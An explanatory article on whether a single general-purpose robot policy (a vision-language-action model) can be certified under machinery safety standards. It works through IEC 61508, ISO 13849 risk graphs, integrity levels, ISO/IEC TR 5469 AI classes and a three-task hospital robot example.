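# Certifying one general-purpose robot policy across tasks with different risk levels

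## What is a general-purpose robot policy, and what does certifying it mean?

In robotics, a policy is the part of a control system that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. A general-purpose policy, or generalist policy, is one trained model that does this for many tasks. A person gives an instruction in ordinary language, such as "wipe the table", and the model produces the movements. To certify such a policy, an independent body would confirm that the policy, or a machine running it, meets stated safety requirements. Engineers developed those requirements mostly for machines that do one job or a few.

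The most common generalist policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in images and language and output robot actions. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write such a policy as π(Aₜ | oₜ), the probability of a set of actions Aₜ given an observation oₜ. The observation consists of the current camera images, the instruction in words, and the robot's readings of its own body, such as joint angles. The output is usually a "chunk", a short run of future movement commands. The robot carries out the chunk, the model computes another from fresh images, and this repeats until the task ends. Most VLAs use only the present moment as input, so if someone walked behind the robot two seconds ago, that doesn't affect what the model computes next.

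*CLIFT* (2026), for example, adapts one of Google DeepMind's VLAs to particular jobs on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The policy receives images from two cameras in the robot's head, the upper-body joint positions, the tilt and heading of the torso, and the height of the base. It returns target angles for the arms and hands, plus a walking velocity and a heading. A separate learned controller converts these into commands for every joint and keeps the robot upright. Each chunk of outputs lasts 1.6 seconds, and the policy computes a new one only after the old one has run out. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers more than two metres in that time.

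Developers usually start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the web, and continue training it on recordings of robots at work. People steering robots by remote control produced much of this data. Kadam and Parsa give figures of about 10,000 hours of robot data for π0, a well-known VLA, and 20,000 hours of first-person human video for a recent version of Nvidia's GR00T. The developer or a customer then usually fine-tunes the model on the robot that will run it. Some teams add reinforcement learning, in which the model improves from the robot's own attempts. The result is a checkpoint, which is one fixed, identifiable version of the model's weights, typically 3 to 7 billion numbers. Developers don't write a separate routine for a task such as wiping tables, and no particular block of the weights is known to contain one.

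For a conventional robot, engineers first write a mathematical model of the system and then design a controller for a specific task (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026, *Foundation Models in Robotics*). This method works well in predictable surroundings, but a new task requires new programming. Much classic safety research also assumed a closed space, such as a factory or laboratory, where someone could press the emergency stop and end the incident (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control*). Kojima, Zhu and colleagues expect newer robots to work in homes and restaurants, in constant contact with people.

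For years, researchers trained a separate policy for each robot, task and environment. These policies are a middle case between hand-written rules and generalist policies. They were learned, and often just as hard to inspect as a generalist policy, but their makers could say what each one was for. A generalist policy has neither hand-written rules nor a short list of jobs.

### The current example: Gemini Robotics 2.5

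Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) calls it the company's "most capable vision-language-action model", with improved dexterity, reliability and safety. In *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports that the company tested it on more than 200 real-world tasks, including portioning food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and pipetting liquids. Success rates were 30% to 100% higher than an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task. Only Google's robotics partners have access so far.

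The model works alongside a separate planning model. In a proof of concept on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid took metal brackets from bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed, with a reported success rate of 96%. A model from the Gemini Robotics ER series (for "embodied reasoning") tracked the overall workflow, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The previous generation already divided the work this way. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes an ER model that talks to people, plans the steps and follows progress, and a VLA that converts vision and language into motor control. Certifying "the policy" therefore requires first deciding whether it includes the planner.

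### One hospital robot, three tasks

Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, imagine one system that folds laundry and might also care for a sick relative. They define a generalist robot broadly, as an embodied AI system that takes a task instruction and sensor observations and acts on the world. For a more clearly defined example, suppose a hospital buys a two-armed mobile robot that runs one checkpoint, and the staff use it for three tasks.

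- Task A is folding laundry in an empty room. The door is shut, and the likely worst outcome is a torn sheet or a jammed gripper.
- Task B is pushing a loaded cart along a shared corridor. Visitors, nurses and people on crutches use the same corridor, and the cart is heavy enough to knock someone down.
- Task C is helping a frail patient stand up. Here the robot has to touch the person and apply force, so keeping robot and human apart is no answer. Stopping dead can do harm too, if the patient is halfway out of the chair and leaning on the robot's arm.

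Only the instruction and the scene change between tasks. The same weights control how the robot places a folded towel on a pile and how fast its arm rises under a patient's elbow.

### The vocabulary of machinery safety

A hazard is a potential source of injury or damage to health. The moving cart in Task B is a hazard even if it never hits anybody. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The same cart at the same speed poses a small risk in a corridor that is closed at night and a much larger one during visiting hours. Some hazards depend on what the objects are. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot leaving a blanket on a space heater.

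A safety function is a function meant to reduce a risk, and whose failure can increase that risk. The robotics standards include well-established examples. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists those that let people and robots share a space, including a monitored stop, slowing down as a person comes closer, and limits on power and force. The definition doesn't specify what performs the function. A light curtain wired to the brakes can stop a robot when someone comes near, and so can a learned model. Parada writes that Gemini Robotics ER 2 can detect people nearby and bring the robot to a safe stop. Folding a towel neatly is not a safety function, even if it matters to the hospital.

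Intended use is the use that the manufacturer's instructions describe. For a press or a saw this is fairly simple, because the machine can do little else. The hospital robot's manual could name laundry as the only intended use, but the checkpoint would still produce movements if a nurse told the robot to help the man in bed four.

Conformity assessment is the procedure for determining whether a product meets the legal requirements. In some cases the manufacturer carries it out alone and signs a declaration, but in others an independent body must take part. Strictly speaking, only the independent body's confirmation is certification, though companies use the word more loosely.

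A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. For Task B, the case might start from the claim that the robot will not injure people in the corridor, split that into claims about speed, braking and detection, and attach test results or calculations to each. Sinha and colleagues expect a safety case for a generalist robot to rely heavily on evaluation. They add that testing for danger in the real world is dangerous, slow and expensive, so much of the evidence will have to come from simulation and other offline tests.

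### Who does what

The model developer trains the checkpoint and knows, at least roughly, what went into it. It may never see the hospital.

The robot manufacturer builds the machine, including its motors, brakes and emergency stop, and writes the instructions that define its intended use. The integrator turns the machine into a working installation, which for the hospital means choosing the cart and the route, setting speed limits, adding sensors where the corridor bends, and assessing the risks of the whole installation. An independent assessor, who should have taken no part in the design, examines the evidence and grants or refuses a certificate. The employer, here the hospital, trains the staff, maintains the equipment and makes sure the robot is used according to its instructions. It is also responsible for the safety of patients, who are not its employees and did not choose to be near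 a robot.

One company can hold several of these roles. In the car-factory trial, Google DeepMind supplied the models, Apptronik the robot and Mercedes-Benz the workplace. At least one of them also had to do the integrator's work.

Generalist policies let users do part of the integrator's job. Giving a conventional robot a new task takes a programmer, and that is a natural time to redo the risk assessment. A nurse can give a robot running a VLA a new task in one sentence, probably without realizing that this used to be part of the integrator's work and without a risk assessment at hand.

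### What a certificate can cover

"Certified" means little until one knows what the assessor examined. It may have been a component, such as a light curtain, which has its own standard, IEC 61496. A light curtain's certificate remains valid in any machine that uses the light curtain properly. The certificate shows that the part meets its specification, but not that it is the right part for the job or is in the right place.

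A checkpoint differs from a component such as a light curtain, whose specification fits on a few pages, because nobody has written an equivalent specification for "follows instructions". Results also do not carry over from one model to another. Along with Gemini Robotics 2.5, Google DeepMind released a test of whether disguised requests can cause a robot's model to behave unsafely. 凤凰网 reports a resistance rate of 99.5% for Gemini 4 Argon, which is not the model that moves the arms.

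An assessor can also certify a robot as a machine, before anyone knows exactly where it will work. ISO 10218-1 does this for industrial robots. ISO 10218-2 covers the application, meaning the robot together with its tools, surroundings and task. Much of the risk appears only at this stage, since a robot arm that is harmless with a sponge may be lethal with a blade. The hospital robot's tasks fall closest to different standards. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, lists ISO 10218 for industrial robots, which Task A most resembles, and ISO 13482 for personal care robots, which is closest to Task C. Task B has much in common with the work of a driverless industrial truck, which ISO 3691-4 covers. *ARC* also observes that the robot standards deal with physical matters such as collision forces and emergency stops. They do not assess whether a system can handle an ambiguous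 instruction or recognise when it should decline to act.

Finally, an assessor can certify an organisation's management process, including how it reviews designs, controls versions, trains its people and handles incident reports. Organisations can get this type of certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. These certificates are worth having, especially for a product that changes often. But a developer with excellent procedures can still ship a checkpoint that makes a robot pull too hard on a patient's arm, and its management certificate would remain valid.

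### Where the difficulty lies

Safety engineers grade each of a robot's safety functions separately, rather than the robot as a whole. They list the functions, estimate the risk that each one controls, and set how reliable it must be and how rigorously it must be developed. The stop that protects people in the corridor might have to meet strict requirements, while the laundry room needs almost none. This keeps costs manageable because the expensive work goes only where a failure could hurt someone. The approach works only if engineers can identify the parts that carry out each function and show that the other parts cannot interfere with them.

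The hospital's checkpoint has no separate part for each task, because all three tasks run through the same weights. Developers mix the training data on purpose, since experience from one task or robot can improve performance on another. An assessor therefore can't isolate the part that handles patients, and research into which internal features of these models produce which behaviour is, as Sinha and colleagues put it, "still nascent in robotics". If the developer retrains the model to fold fitted sheets better, the checkpoint for Task C changes too.

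## How do integrity levels match safety effort to risk?

Under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, engineers estimate how often and how badly a machine with no protection would hurt someone, then decide how much risk people can tolerate. The safety functions must remove the excess risk. An integrity level expresses the size of that reduction on a short scale, and a higher level requires more reliability and more rigour.

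Suppose a boiler without protection would burst about once in ten years, and its owner can tolerate one burst in 5,000 years. The protection system has to cut the risk by a factor of 500, so it may fail at most once in every 500 times it has to act. That falls within Safety Integrity Level 2 (SIL 2), which covers failure probabilities between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. This calculation is valid only if the fault that raises the pressure doesn't also disable the protection. Redmill (2000), in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, wrote that claiming this independence takes "a very strong argument".

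The example also assumes that the protection prevents every burst unless it fails, which is rarely true. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, gives the risk reduction that people actually get as

δR(act) = δR(max) − δR(c) − δR(l)

Here δR(max) is the risk reduction the function would provide if it never failed. For the stop that protects people in the hospital corridor (Task B), this reduction depends on the sensors' range and how quickly the cart brakes. The cart will hit someone who steps out of a doorway half a metre ahead even if every part works. δR(l) is the protection lost when the function fails to operate. δR(c) is the new risk created when it operates wrongly, for example by braking so hard for a shadow that the load falls on somebody. An integrity level limits both kinds of failure, but it can't make up for a function that reduces risk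 too little when it works. Fowler therefore argues that engineers must assess the failure-free case before they set a level.

An integrity level applies to a safety function. Fowler quotes a note in IEC 61508 that a SIL "is not a property of a system, subsystem, element or component". A hospital that asked for "a SIL 2 policy" would first have to say which safety function the policy should perform.

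### The failure-rate bands

A boiler may need its protection once in ten years, while the corridor stop may have to act several times an hour. IEC 61508 separates these cases at one demand per year. For protection needed more often than that, engineers count dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave people without the protection. If the corridor stop fails unnoticed, the next pedestrian may arrive within a minute, so how often it fails matters more than its chance of failing on any single occasion. Almost all machinery needs its protection more than once a year, according to *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a guide from the German accident insurers' research institute.

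Most machine builders use the Performance Levels (PL) of ISO 13849 instead of SILs. Hauke and colleagues report a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which 90% of 715 respondents used that standard. Both scales are based on dangerous failures per hour, so one table can show both.

| Dangerous failures per hour | Performance Level | SIL | One dangerous failure in roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a | none | 1 to 11 years |
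| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b | 1 | 11 to 38 years |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 | 38 to 114 years |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | none | 4 | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

The last column assumes one machine that runs continuously. Across 1,000 such machines, a function that only just meets PL e would fail dangerously about once a year in total.

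Machinery doesn't use SIL 4, which is for larger risks than a single machine usually poses. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft third edition of IEC 61508's first part, sets the lowest target for a single safety system at 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. The committee regards this as the limit of what relatively complex systems can currently achieve. The 2010 second edition is still the published one, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third.

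### The risk graph

Few manufacturers can quantify the risk of an unprotected machine, so ISO 13849 provides a decision tree, called the risk graph, that sets the required Performance Level from three either-or judgements. Engineers go through it once for each safety function, rating the danger as if that function did not exist.

Assigning an integrity level starts with the severity of the possible injury. S1 is a slight injury that normally heals, such as a bruise, and S2 is death or a serious injury that normally doesn't heal, such as the loss of a finger.

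Engineers next rate exposure. They choose F2 if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes or spend more than a twentieth of the machine's operating time there, and F1 otherwise. The rating is the same whether one person is exposed twenty times or twenty people are exposed once each.

Finally, engineers judge whether a person could avoid the harm. P1 means that this is possible under certain conditions, and P2 that it is scarcely possible. The rating depends on speed, room to move and the person's training. Engineers may not assume that the control system will help, because it could be what has failed. Hauke and colleagues give the example of rollers that move in the direction of the operator's hand. The rollers can't trap the hand while the controls work, but a control fault could reverse them so that, in the worst case, they pull the hand in.

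S1, F1 and P1 together give PL a. Serious injury adds two levels, and frequent exposure and poor chances of avoidance each add one, so the worst combination gives PL e.

Engineers may then lower the level by one if a hazardous event is improbable. They can argue that the machine's ordinary controls are reliable or that comparable machines have a good accident record, but the result may not be lower than the level those machines already have. A maker of generalist robots would find this reduction hard to justify, because the robot's ordinary control is the policy itself and comparable machines have hardly any accident record yet.

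Hauke and colleagues use a paper-cutting guillotine as a worked example. The blade can amputate a hand (S2), the operator reaches under it on every cycle (F2), and it drops too fast to dodge (P2). All six of the machine's safety functions therefore need PL e, including the light curtain that halts the cut if a second person reaches in. The blade can also cut someone while at rest, but the clamping bar covers the edge mechanically, so that hazard needs no safety function and gets no level.

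The graph described here is from the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1. The 2023 edition adds guidance on judging whether a hazard can be avoided. IBF Solutions, which sells risk-assessment software, describes a method in which engineers grade five factors, including how quickly the hazardous situation develops, as A, B or C. The combination of grades determines whether they choose P1 or P2.

### Levels for the three hospital tasks

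The table below applies the graph to one safety function in each of the hospital robot's tasks. The ratings are illustrative. A real assessment would examine many more functions. If a standard exists for the specific type of machine, its requirements take precedence over the general ones, according to the draft of ISO 13849-2 (ISO, 2026).

| Task | Safety function | Severity | Exposure | Avoidance | Required level |
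|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: folding laundry | Stop the arm when someone opens the door | Slight: a bruise or pinched finger (S1) | Rare: staff collect towels a few times a day (F1) | Possible: there is room to step back (P1) | PL a |
| B: pushing the cart | Stop the cart when a person is in its path | Serious: a broken hip (S2) | Frequent: people pass all day (F2) | Possible: the cart is easy to see and moves at walking pace (P1) | PL d |
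| C: helping a patient stand | Limit the force and speed of the arm | Serious: a fracture or a fall (S2) | Frequent: the robot touches the patient throughout (F2) | Hardly possible: a frail person can't pull free (P2) | PL e |

Between Task A and Task C the permitted failure rate drops by a factor of about 1,000.

Changing one judgement can change the required level. If the assessor gives more weight to the people on crutches in the corridor, who can't jump aside, Task B goes from P1 to P2 and from PL d to PL e. If the manufacturer makes the cart light and pads it so well that a collision only causes bruises, severity falls to S1 and the same stop needs only PL b. Engineers may count the padding because it works without the control system. If the robot's gripper in the laundry room proves strong enough to crush a finger and injure it permanently, Task A rises to PL c.

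Exposure in Task C is awkward to rate because the rule compares it with the operating time of the whole machine. If the robot runs for 16 hours a day, mostly folding laundry, and helps eight patients for five minutes each, it spends 40 minutes with patients, less than a twentieth of its operating time. Read literally, the rule gives F1, and the force limit needs only PL d. A robot that only lifted patients would get F2 and PL e, though each patient would face the same danger. An assessor who notices this problem can avoid it by rating exposure within the task, as the table does.

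### Random faults and systematic failures

A level consists of a numerical target for random hardware faults and a set of development methods against systematic failures.

Random faults, such as a relay contact welding shut or a force sensor drifting after years of use, come from wear and chance. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but manufacturers know roughly how often such parts fail, so engineers can calculate a failure rate for the whole safety function. For ISO 13849, they combine each part's average time to a dangerous failure, the share of faults that self-tests detect, the number of independent channels, and the precautions against one cause disabling both channels. In the more demanding designs, a single fault must not disable the function, so two channels check each other and either can stop the machine.

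Systematic failures come from the specification, the design, the software or the way people use the machine, and they persist until someone changes the cause. Suppose the engineers set the arm's force limit in Task C for a healthy adult, but the ward treats people with brittle bones. Every copy of the robot then has the same flaw from its first day. A second channel doesn't help, because it enforces the same wrong limit. Hauke and colleagues warn that even the best failure figures are of no benefit if engineers overlook such fundamentals.

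Software belongs entirely to this second group. It doesn't wear out, so all its faults are systematic, according to Redmill, and engineers have no failure rates to start from. The standards prescribe methods instead. Developers specify what the safety function must do, have the specification checked for gaps and contradictions, design the program in modules, and test the modules, their combination and the finished product against the specification. SIL 1 requires sound basic practice, which for Redmill includes documented and repeatable processes, thorough verification and independent assessment. Each higher level adds rigour. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 has stricter software requirements than its predecessor because machine builders now rely more on software for safety, according to BSI's *Safety of machinery safety related parts of control systems* (2023).

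IEC writes in the 2025 draft that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but it lets developers claim that a safety function achieves its target failure rate if they have met all the requirements. For software, "10⁻⁷ per hour" therefore means that the developers followed the methods for that level, and nobody has measured the rate. Whether developers can make such a claim for software they trained instead of wrote is a separate question.

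### The scales for cars and aircraft

Carmakers use Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), which run from A to D under ISO 26262. Engineers rate the severity of the injury, exposure (how much of the time the car is in a situation where the fault would matter), and controllability (whether a typical driver could still prevent the harm). Loss of braking on all wheels gets ASIL D, and loss of the rear brakes alone gets ASIL C. Below ASIL A, ordinary quality management is enough. This method resembles the risk graph, except that it considers whether the driver can avoid the harm, while in the hospital the person who has to avoid the robot is usually the one it might injure.

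A 1994 British guideline for vehicle software relied on controllability alone, with five grades from "nuisance only" to "uncontrollable". Redmill reports that the guideline omitted numerical failure rates because nobody could measure low rates in software with confidence.

Aviation uses design assurance levels, from A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic to E for those whose failure doesn't affect safety. The effect of the failure sets the level, and rare exposure doesn't lower it. If the hospital used a scale like this, the corridor stop and the patient force limit would probably get the same level, since the failure of either could end in a fatal fall. The risk graph puts them a level apart only because people in a corridor can usually step aside.

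### Criticisms and replies

Two engineers can disagree when they fill in the same risk graph. Each judgement has only two options, and the choice between "possible" and "scarcely possible" can change the permitted failure rate tenfold. The five-factor method in the 2023 edition is one way to address this. Another is to compare the result with existing machines, as Hauke and colleagues do to confirm PL e for the guillotine. But more detailed scoring isn't automatically better founded. Nix (2023), in *Safety of Machinery Does ISO 13849 1 2023 work for you*, criticises the same edition's scoring method for protection against electromagnetic interference because its developers had published no peer-reviewed work or trial data on it.

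The labels also mean different things in different standards. In Redmill's comparison, IEC 61508 bases a SIL on the risk reduction needed, the 1994 vehicle guideline used only the consequence of failure, and a British defence standard used both. A supplier who advertises "SIL 3" without naming the standard tells the buyer very little, but can fix this fairly easily by naming the standard and the safety function.

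A more serious objection, which Bishop (2005) raises in *SILs and Software*, is that the link between methods and failure rates has no technical basis. Johnson, in *Safety Integrity Levels*, calls the reasoning circular because engineers who can't measure the failure rate of software use a recommended process instead, but can't measure whether that process worked either.

Bishop used data from a real project that complied with SIL 1 and had 200,000 lines of new code. The developers found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and Bishop estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained when operational testing began. With that estimate, a worst-case formula gave one dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours, while SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures. The equipment later ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, which suggests that the prediction was pessimistic.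 Even so, Bishop's most generous estimate was only 14,000 hours. The system was still safe enough for its purpose because measures outside the software limited the harm from dangerous failures.

This is one project from two decades ago, though Bishop describes it as fairly typical. It gives good reason to doubt that following the SIL 1 methods delivers the SIL 1 failure rate. The methods may still be useful, and because their purpose is to remove faults, Bishop proposes a target for how many dangerous faults they leave. With T hours of testing and a permitted dangerous failure rate λ, the expected number left in the program should be no more than e × λ × T, where e is about 2.718. For SIL 1 and 10,000 hours of testing, this limit is 0.27, which means at least a 73% chance that no dangerous fault remains. Each higher level divides the limit by ten, which to some degree justifies the extra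 rigour. The formula assumes that people use the software in the same way throughout, which would be difficult to ensure for a robot that gets new instructions every day.

Bishop also points out that the number of faults grows with the size of the program. By his estimate, the same process applied to 10,000 lines instead of 200,000 would have left about 0.05 dangerous faults, few enough to meet the SIL 1 target. Developers who want a high integrity level therefore have a strong reason to keep the safety function small.

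## Can a learned policy be given an integrity level?

A claim that software meets an integrity level rests on the use of prescribed development methods, which assume that people write the specification, design and code. Training produces the weights of a generalist policy, so some of the prescribed checks cannot be applied to them.

Some safety engineers conclude that integrity levels don't fit learned software. Others reply that a learned system can need a level like any other, and that only the method for proving the system meets that level has to change.

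### The case against

On this view, an integrity level requires a specification, a trace from each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and a design that people can review. A network trained on demonstrations has none of these in the usual form. ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), describes the problem in detail. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted the report unchanged.

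In machine learning, the choice of training data takes the place of the specification. Recordings may include people on crutches, but they don't contain a requirement such as "stop for a person on crutches". Writing the specification afterwards is also hard. "Detect all pedestrians" is easy to state, but defining every case is difficult, and TR 5469 gives the person in a wheelchair as an example.

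This premise is weaker for narrow functions. Existing standards for protective sensors divide "detect a person" into measurable requirements, such as a certain number of pixels returning a value within a stated tolerance. These requirements apply whether a programmer wrote the detector or a network learned it. The hospital could specify "stop the cart when a person is in its path" (Task B) in roughly this way. It would struggle to specify "help the patient stand without hurting them" (Task C), because that depends on the patient's strength, balance and pain, and on what the patient does next.

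Traceability also fails, because nobody can identify which of a learned policy's weights address a given risk. In conventional software, engineers assign one or more protective measures to each risk and try to keep the measures from interfering with each other, so they can test each one separately. Suppose a robot nearly hits a visitor on crutches, and the developer adds recordings of people on crutches to the training data. The retrained policy may respond better to people on crutches but worse to people in wheelchairs, so the developer has to test both again.

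The third premise concerns review. A conventional program's structure partly matches the structure of the problem, which helps reviewers and testers decide where to look. A network's layers don't correspond to hazards in this way. TR 5469 goes through the software methods in IEC 61508 row by row. Many of them still work, including black-box testing, version control and analysing the impact of a change. Coding rules work for the libraries that run the network but are "very difficult" to apply to the model itself, and formal proof is hardly possible for a whole AI application. A developer could apply many of these methods and still have no reviewed design for the part that decides how the robot moves.

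In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) doubt that new tables of machine learning methods, graded by SIL like the old ones, would work. The new methods should be as effective as the old ones at the same SIL, but the standards never state how effective the old ones are. Adler and Klaes also estimate that models for common classification tasks are wrong between once in 10 and once in 1,000 times, too often for SIL 4, which allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands.

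The gap is wider for functions that have to act often. If ten people an hour step in front of the cart and a learned detector misses one in 1,000, it misses someone about once every 100 hours. PL d, the level required for the corridor stop, allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. The real gap may be smaller, since the detector processes many images of each person, but those images often share whatever caused the error, such as poor light or an unusual posture.

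### AI in IEC 61508

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" in its table of software design techniques and marks it "NR", or not recommended, for SIL 2 to SIL 4. Developers may still use the technique if they justify it and the assessor agrees, so the entry is not a ban on AI, though people sometimes read it as one.

Braband and Schäbe (2020) explain in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* that the entry refers only to AI that corrects faults in a control system, where it would make the system's reaction to a fault unpredictable. A network that controls the system from the start isn't reacting to a fault, so the entry doesn't cover it. The 2010 edition therefore neither forbids a learned safety function nor offers methods designed for one. Developers have only the general software requirements to follow, and they can't fully meet them.

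The third edition changes this only in part. IEC's 2025 draft of Part 1 sorts AI software into three technology classes, also used in TR 5469, by how well existing safety methods suit it. The draft applies in full to Class I, where existing methods are enough. It applies to Class II, where they need additions, only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. For Class III, where no adequate methods are known, the draft offers no route to a SIL for the software. According to a note, a SIL can still apply to the hardware that runs it.

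Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC (2026) still lists Part 1 as in development. The summary of changes describes the treatment of AI as a clarification of scope, with references to outside guidance. For Part 3, which contains the software methods, IEC (2026) lists changes to traceability, support tools and regression testing, but none specifically for AI techniques. Developers will have to look in TS 22440 for how to qualify a learned safety function.

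### The case for

Braband works for the train maker Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the testing company TÜV Rheinland. They start from the fact that engineers set a safety integrity level (SIL) by considering what happens if a control system misbehaves, treating the system itself as a black box. The required level is the same whether a programmer wrote the controller or a training run produced it, because a wrong movement can break a patient's hip either way. Braband and Schäbe expect that nursing robots that give medicine or carry patients would "surely" need a SIL, while an assistance system normally wouldn't if a person can always override it.

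TR 5469 contains the same principle, which is hard to dispute. The force limit in Task C needed PL e before anyone had decided what would implement it. Developers still have to show that they have reached the required level, and Braband and Schäbe propose changing how they do so.

The standards treat software faults as systematic and give them no share of the permitted failure rate. Braband and Schäbe would treat a learned model's errors as statistical and charge them to the budget for random failures. They illustrate this with a classifier that has a single input. In the hospital corridor, this could be a sensor whose readings tend to be low when a person is ahead and high when the way is clear. The cart stops if the reading is at or below a threshold z. If the readings for people follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the chance of missing a person is

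α = 1 − Φ((z − m)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The developers don't know m and σ exactly, so they estimate them from training data and use the unfavourable end of each confidence interval. Each of the two bounds has a probability γ of being wrong, so the learned part uses up α + 2γ of the budget. SIL 1 allows at most one failure in ten demands. Braband and Schäbe give half of this to the hardware and half to the classifier, so that α + 2γ = 0.05, for example with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125.

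If m and σ were known, this would put the threshold about 2 standard deviations above the mean reading for people. The allowance for uncertainty raises it to about 3.6 estimated standard deviations with only 20 training readings of people, and to about 2.1 with 1,000. A higher threshold makes the cart stop more often in an empty corridor, so having less data leads to more false alarms rather than more missed people.

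All this depends on knowing that the readings follow a normal distribution, which is why Braband and Schäbe call the example academic. A generalist policy takes in camera images and a sentence, and nobody has a comparable formula for how those are distributed. As a research challenge, Braband and Schäbe ask for a safety argument for a classifier that separates points on a plane into two groups, when the process that generates the points is unknown. The argument may rest only on assumptions that can reasonably be checked in practice. They conclude that if nobody can provide such an argument, at least some classes of AI algorithms can't be used for safety.

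It is also debatable whether these errors are random. A fixed checkpoint always computes the same output from the same input, unless the developer feeds in random numbers, so the variation comes from the robot's surroundings. An error rate therefore describes a checkpoint in a particular environment, and it may no longer hold if the hospital moves the robot to a children's ward. Two copies of the checkpoint that check each other would also tend to make the same mistakes. Braband and Schäbe accept the point about environments and require every copy to work in conditions similar to those of its training, which is a severe restriction for a robot sold mainly on its ability to work almost anywhere.

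### How TR 5469 classifies AI

TR 5469 combines the technology class with a usage level, which describes what the AI does in the system. Neither replaces the SIL or PL, which engineers still derive from the risk.

- Class I covers AI that developers can build and review under existing safety standards. Examples are simple models whose parameters an engineer sets by hand, and some learned models that people can fully analyse afterwards.
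- Class II covers AI for which the existing standards aren't enough, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- Class III covers AI for which no such additional methods are known.

A single product usually contains components of more than one class. The software libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while deep learning models are more likely to be Class II or III under TR 5469.

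There are six usage levels. The hospital examples below are illustrative.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A network detects people and triggers the cart's brakes |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make decisions automatically | A network warns technicians that a force sensor is drifting |
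| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | A coding model helps write the brake controller |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that can't make decisions automatically | A coding model helps write the sensor-drift warning |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The policy steers the cart, and so influences how often the brakes must act |
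| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | The policy folds towels, and a separate circuit cuts the power if the door opens |

Developers can use the existing standards for Class I at every usage level. Class II needs additional requirements at levels A1 to C. For Class III at those levels, no suitable set of methods was known when ISO and IEC published the report in January 2024. At level D, developers can use all three classes under existing safety principles, because the AI is sufficiently separated from the safety function. Level D is also the only level at which a model may continue to learn during operation.

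Class II also requires developers to choose the properties the system should have, select methods to achieve them and set criteria for accepting the results, for each of three stages: data collection, training and operation. They then combine the results into an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. For the data, they check that every hazardous scenario they have identified appears, and that the test data include reasonable variations of each. They also check that the data are plentiful and diverse enough, and that small changes in the input don't change the result. For the corridor detector, this might mean collecting images of people on crutches, including some taken from behind, in dim light or with the person partly hidden by a door.

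#### Where a generalist policy falls

If the policy only performs the task, it belongs at Level C or D. The laundry room is the easiest case for Level D, since the policy doesn't affect how often staff open the door, and the power cut works without the policy.

The corridor case is more difficult, even if a conventional laser scanner and brakes do all the stopping. The policy chooses how close the cart drives to people, and TR 5469 gives AI that raises or lowers the demand on a safety system as an example of Level C. A Class III policy would then have no recognised set of methods, even though it performs no safety function. To argue for Level D, the integrator could limit the cart's speed with a separate controller and design the scanner and brakes for the worst commands the policy might give. An assessor would have to decide whether that is enough separation.

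In Task C the policy itself may perform a safety function. A separate device can limit the arm's force, but it can't easily determine whether a patient who is halfway out of the chair still needs support. If the manufacturer relies on the policy to keep holding the patient, the policy is at Level A1.

The learned component's class then determines whether there is a known way to show that it meets the required integrity level. A detector that only detects people in corridors could reasonably count as Class II, because engineers can list the hazardous scenarios and collect data for each. They cannot list every scenario for a policy that accepts any instruction, so Class III seems more realistic unless the manufacturer restricts the policy's tasks. There is no known way to show that a Class III policy at Level A1 meets PL e.

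Learned detection can still add protection without performing the safety function. Level C includes AI that reduces risk further but isn't critical to keeping it acceptable. The hospital could add a learned person detector that slows the cart early, provided the scanner and brake are sufficient without it.

### The successor, TS 22440

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it provides information, not binding requirements. ISO and IEC are developing a three-part technical specification, TS 22440, to add those requirements. Part 1 contains the requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a project in May 2024. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, and a draft at that stage normally goes through another ballot.

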